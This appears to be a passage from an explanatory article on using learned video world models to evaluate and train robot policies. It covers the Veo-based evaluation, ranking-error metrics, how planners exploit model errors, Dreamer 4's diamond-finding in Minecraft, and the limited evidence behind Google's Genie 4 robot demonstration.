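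Accurate trajectories don't guarantee useful predictions either, because the arm can follow the right path while the object it should be holding moves incorrectly. *BWM* (2026) lists the correlation between robot policies' success rates inside each model and their success rates in a conventional simulator. The correlation was 0.986 for Ctrl-World and 0.658 for IRASim.

### Testing robot policies in a video model

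Developers of robot policies need to know which version works best, and real trials are slow. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) replaced some of these trials with generated video. The team trained Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict the views of four cameras from the robot's planned movements. A policy chose its next movements from the generated views, and the model then generated what would follow.

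The team compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction across five tasks. It ran more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded.

The simulator also worked for some situations outside the training data. The team used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, then built the same scenes with real props. The simulator correctly predicted that distracting toys would reduce the strongest policy's performance least and that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce it most. It also revealed dangerous behaviour. The policy drove the gripper into a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on scissors lying on the keyboard. It did both again with real props.

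Papers from 2026 also report close agreement for their simulators. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that learned from a robot's unsupervised play, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes HF-WM, which models failures as well as successes. For BWM, *DreamTrue* (2026) and *PrimeSim* (2026), the true success rates come from conventional simulators instead of real robots. In the table, $r$ is the correlation between predicted and true success rates.

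| Simulator | Policies | Standard | Policy reacts to generated frames | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | Various | Real robot | Yes | $r$ = 0.877 |
| HF-WM | 6 | Real robots | No | $r$ = 0.983 |
| *BWM* | 5 | RoboTwin simulator | Yes | $r$ = 0.978 |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 | RoboTwin simulator | No | Average error 7.1 points |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | LIBERO simulator | Yes | Average error 2.8 points |

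HF-WM and DreamTrue had an easier task because they received actions that a policy had already chosen, so a badly generated frame could not change the policy's next move. Agreement with a conventional simulator is also weaker evidence than agreement with reality, since *WorldArena 2.0* found only a weak link between success in the RoboTwin simulator and success on a real robot.

### A correct ranking with the wrong details

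Suppose three policies actually succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, and a simulator predicts 50%, 30% and 10%. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, and the correlation is a perfect 1, but every estimate is 30 percentage points too low. A developer could use the simulator to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is ready for a factory.

Robotics researchers often measure ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation:

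$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the wrong order}\,]$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator reverses the order of the pair and 0 otherwise. The MMRV in the example is zero, but it would be $(0.2+0.2+0)/3$, or about 0.13, if the simulator swapped the top two policies. Like correlation, MMRV doesn't penalize a constant error.

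A high correlation can also hide errors among the best policies, the ones a developer is choosing between. *PrimeSim* includes an ordinary Wan 2.2 model, adapted to the same robot tasks, as a comparison. Its correlation was 0.91, but it underestimated the three best policies, whose true rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. It therefore predicted about 67%, 69% and 67%, which put the best policy last of the three.

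Bias can also make policies look better than they are. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks too easy, though the comparison used only five real attempts per policy and task. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* showed failed grasps as completed ones. The line fitted to their predictions was $y=0.919x+0.087$, where $x$ is the real success rate and $y$ the predicted one, so the weakest policies were overestimated most. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, while an 80% policy would appear to succeed 82% of the time.

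A simulator can predict a robot's success rate correctly but get the causes of failure wrong. If a robot usually drops cups but the simulator shows it missing them, the developer may waste time improving its aim. *PlayWorld* compared the kinds of failure as well as the rates, and found that the simulated and real distributions broadly agreed.

The Veo simulator also has limits. Its episodes lasted eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and in one example a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

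Better information about state seems to help. *Physical Canvas* (2026) reports that training a model with state supervision raised its average correlation with real outcomes from 0.602 to 0.885 across four tasks. The correlation improved most on handling test tubes and blocks and barely improved on a Rubik's Cube, where it was already close to the maximum without state supervision.

### When the search finds the model's mistakes

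A model's errors are unlikely to do much harm when it only ranks a few existing policies. Planning and training are riskier because they search for actions the model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

If many candidate plans are equally good and the model's score for each is off by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the planner picks the plan whose score is most overestimated. On average, that overestimate is about $1.5\sigma$ with 10 candidates and $3.2\sigma$ with 1,000, so a wider search raises the winning score without improving the plan. When plans differ in quality, more candidates can still help. In *World-in-World*, raising the average number of simulations per episode from 3 to 11 increased one model's success on the recognition task from 53.4% to 61.0%. V-JEPA 2-AC reduces this risk by repeatedly narrowing its search around the best candidates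 and then using their average, which lessens the effect of any single error.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem for policies. A model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies,

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi_1)>J_{\text{model}}(\pi_2)\quad\text{while}\quad J_{\text{real}}(\pi_1)<J_{\text{real}}(\pi_2)$$

where $J$ is the reward a policy can expect. The models that put Octo above OpenVLA meet this definition. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, as it is whenever a neural network is learning one. It also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on the length of planning within which an agent can avoid the problem.

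The same problem arises in robot training. According to *WoVR* (2026), early errors in a long rollout can lead to a false success, which a policy trained on that rollout then learns to pursue. The method therefore starts some rollouts close to decisive moments, such as points where the current policy fails, so errors have less time to build up. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead adds a model that scores each stretch of a rollout for hallucination and lowers the reward for the worst stretches.

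### Dreamer 4 and the diamond

The best evidence that training in a learned model can work comes from *Minecraft*. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and never practised in the game itself. An experienced player takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

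The training had three phases. The team first trained a world model on the recordings. It then taught a policy to imitate the players and a reward model to recognise completed tasks. Finally the policy practised inside the world model. Each practice run started from a recorded moment, the policy chose actions, the world model predicted the results, and the reward model scored them. Another network estimated the rewards that would come after the run ended, so the runs themselves could be short. In simplified form, the policy maximized

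$$\text{predicted reward}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}})$$

where KL measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, the version that imitated people, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages odd behaviour that pays only because the model is wrong about it. Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play instead of selected successes, because successes alone would have made its predictions too optimistic.

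They then tested the agent in the real game, where exploiting the model's errors would not help it. In 1,000 hour-long episodes, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an imitation policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model. It found a diamond in 0.7% of episodes, which is poor by human standards, but no earlier agent had found any by learning only from recordings.

People playing inside Dreamer 4's world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed only 5 of 16 in the larger version of Oasis, which tended to add large structures after a player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds. That was enough for training the agent because the real game kept track of the world during the agent's test, and the model only had to teach the agent what its next actions would do.

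Dreamer 4 also falls between the two designs compared earlier. Its world model predicts compact latents that a decoder can turn into video, but the policy learns directly from the latents, so practice doesn't require rendering video. The world model runs at 21 frames a second on one H100 processor. *Minecraft* is a favourable case because it has fixed rules and thousands of hours of play with action labels. Robots have neither, although in one experiment the model kept most of its accuracy in following actions when only 100 of the 2,541 hours had labels.

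### What Google shows for Genie 4

Google DeepMind's robot demonstration, in which Gemini 4 Argon writes captions and Genie 4 renders them, is much weaker evidence. On its *Genie 4* page, the company calls this an early application and lists the training of agents such as SIMA, its agent for virtual 3D worlds, as a future one. It gives no success rates for either and no comparison with a real robot.

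The captions in the demonstration describe steps in words, whereas a robot needs exact joint movements. The video therefore shows what a successful attempt might look like, but not whether any particular movement of a real arm would succeed. Runway's GWM-1 robot model does accept robot commands, and the company also offers it for testing policies, but its announcement includes no figures on how well the results match real trials.

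Google DeepMind could run such a test, since its robotics team has already run one with Veo. To do the same with Genie 4, it would have to connect a policy's movements to the simulation and run the same policies on real robots. To test SIMA, it could train one copy of the agent in Genie 4's worlds and another without them, then compare the two in games neither had played.
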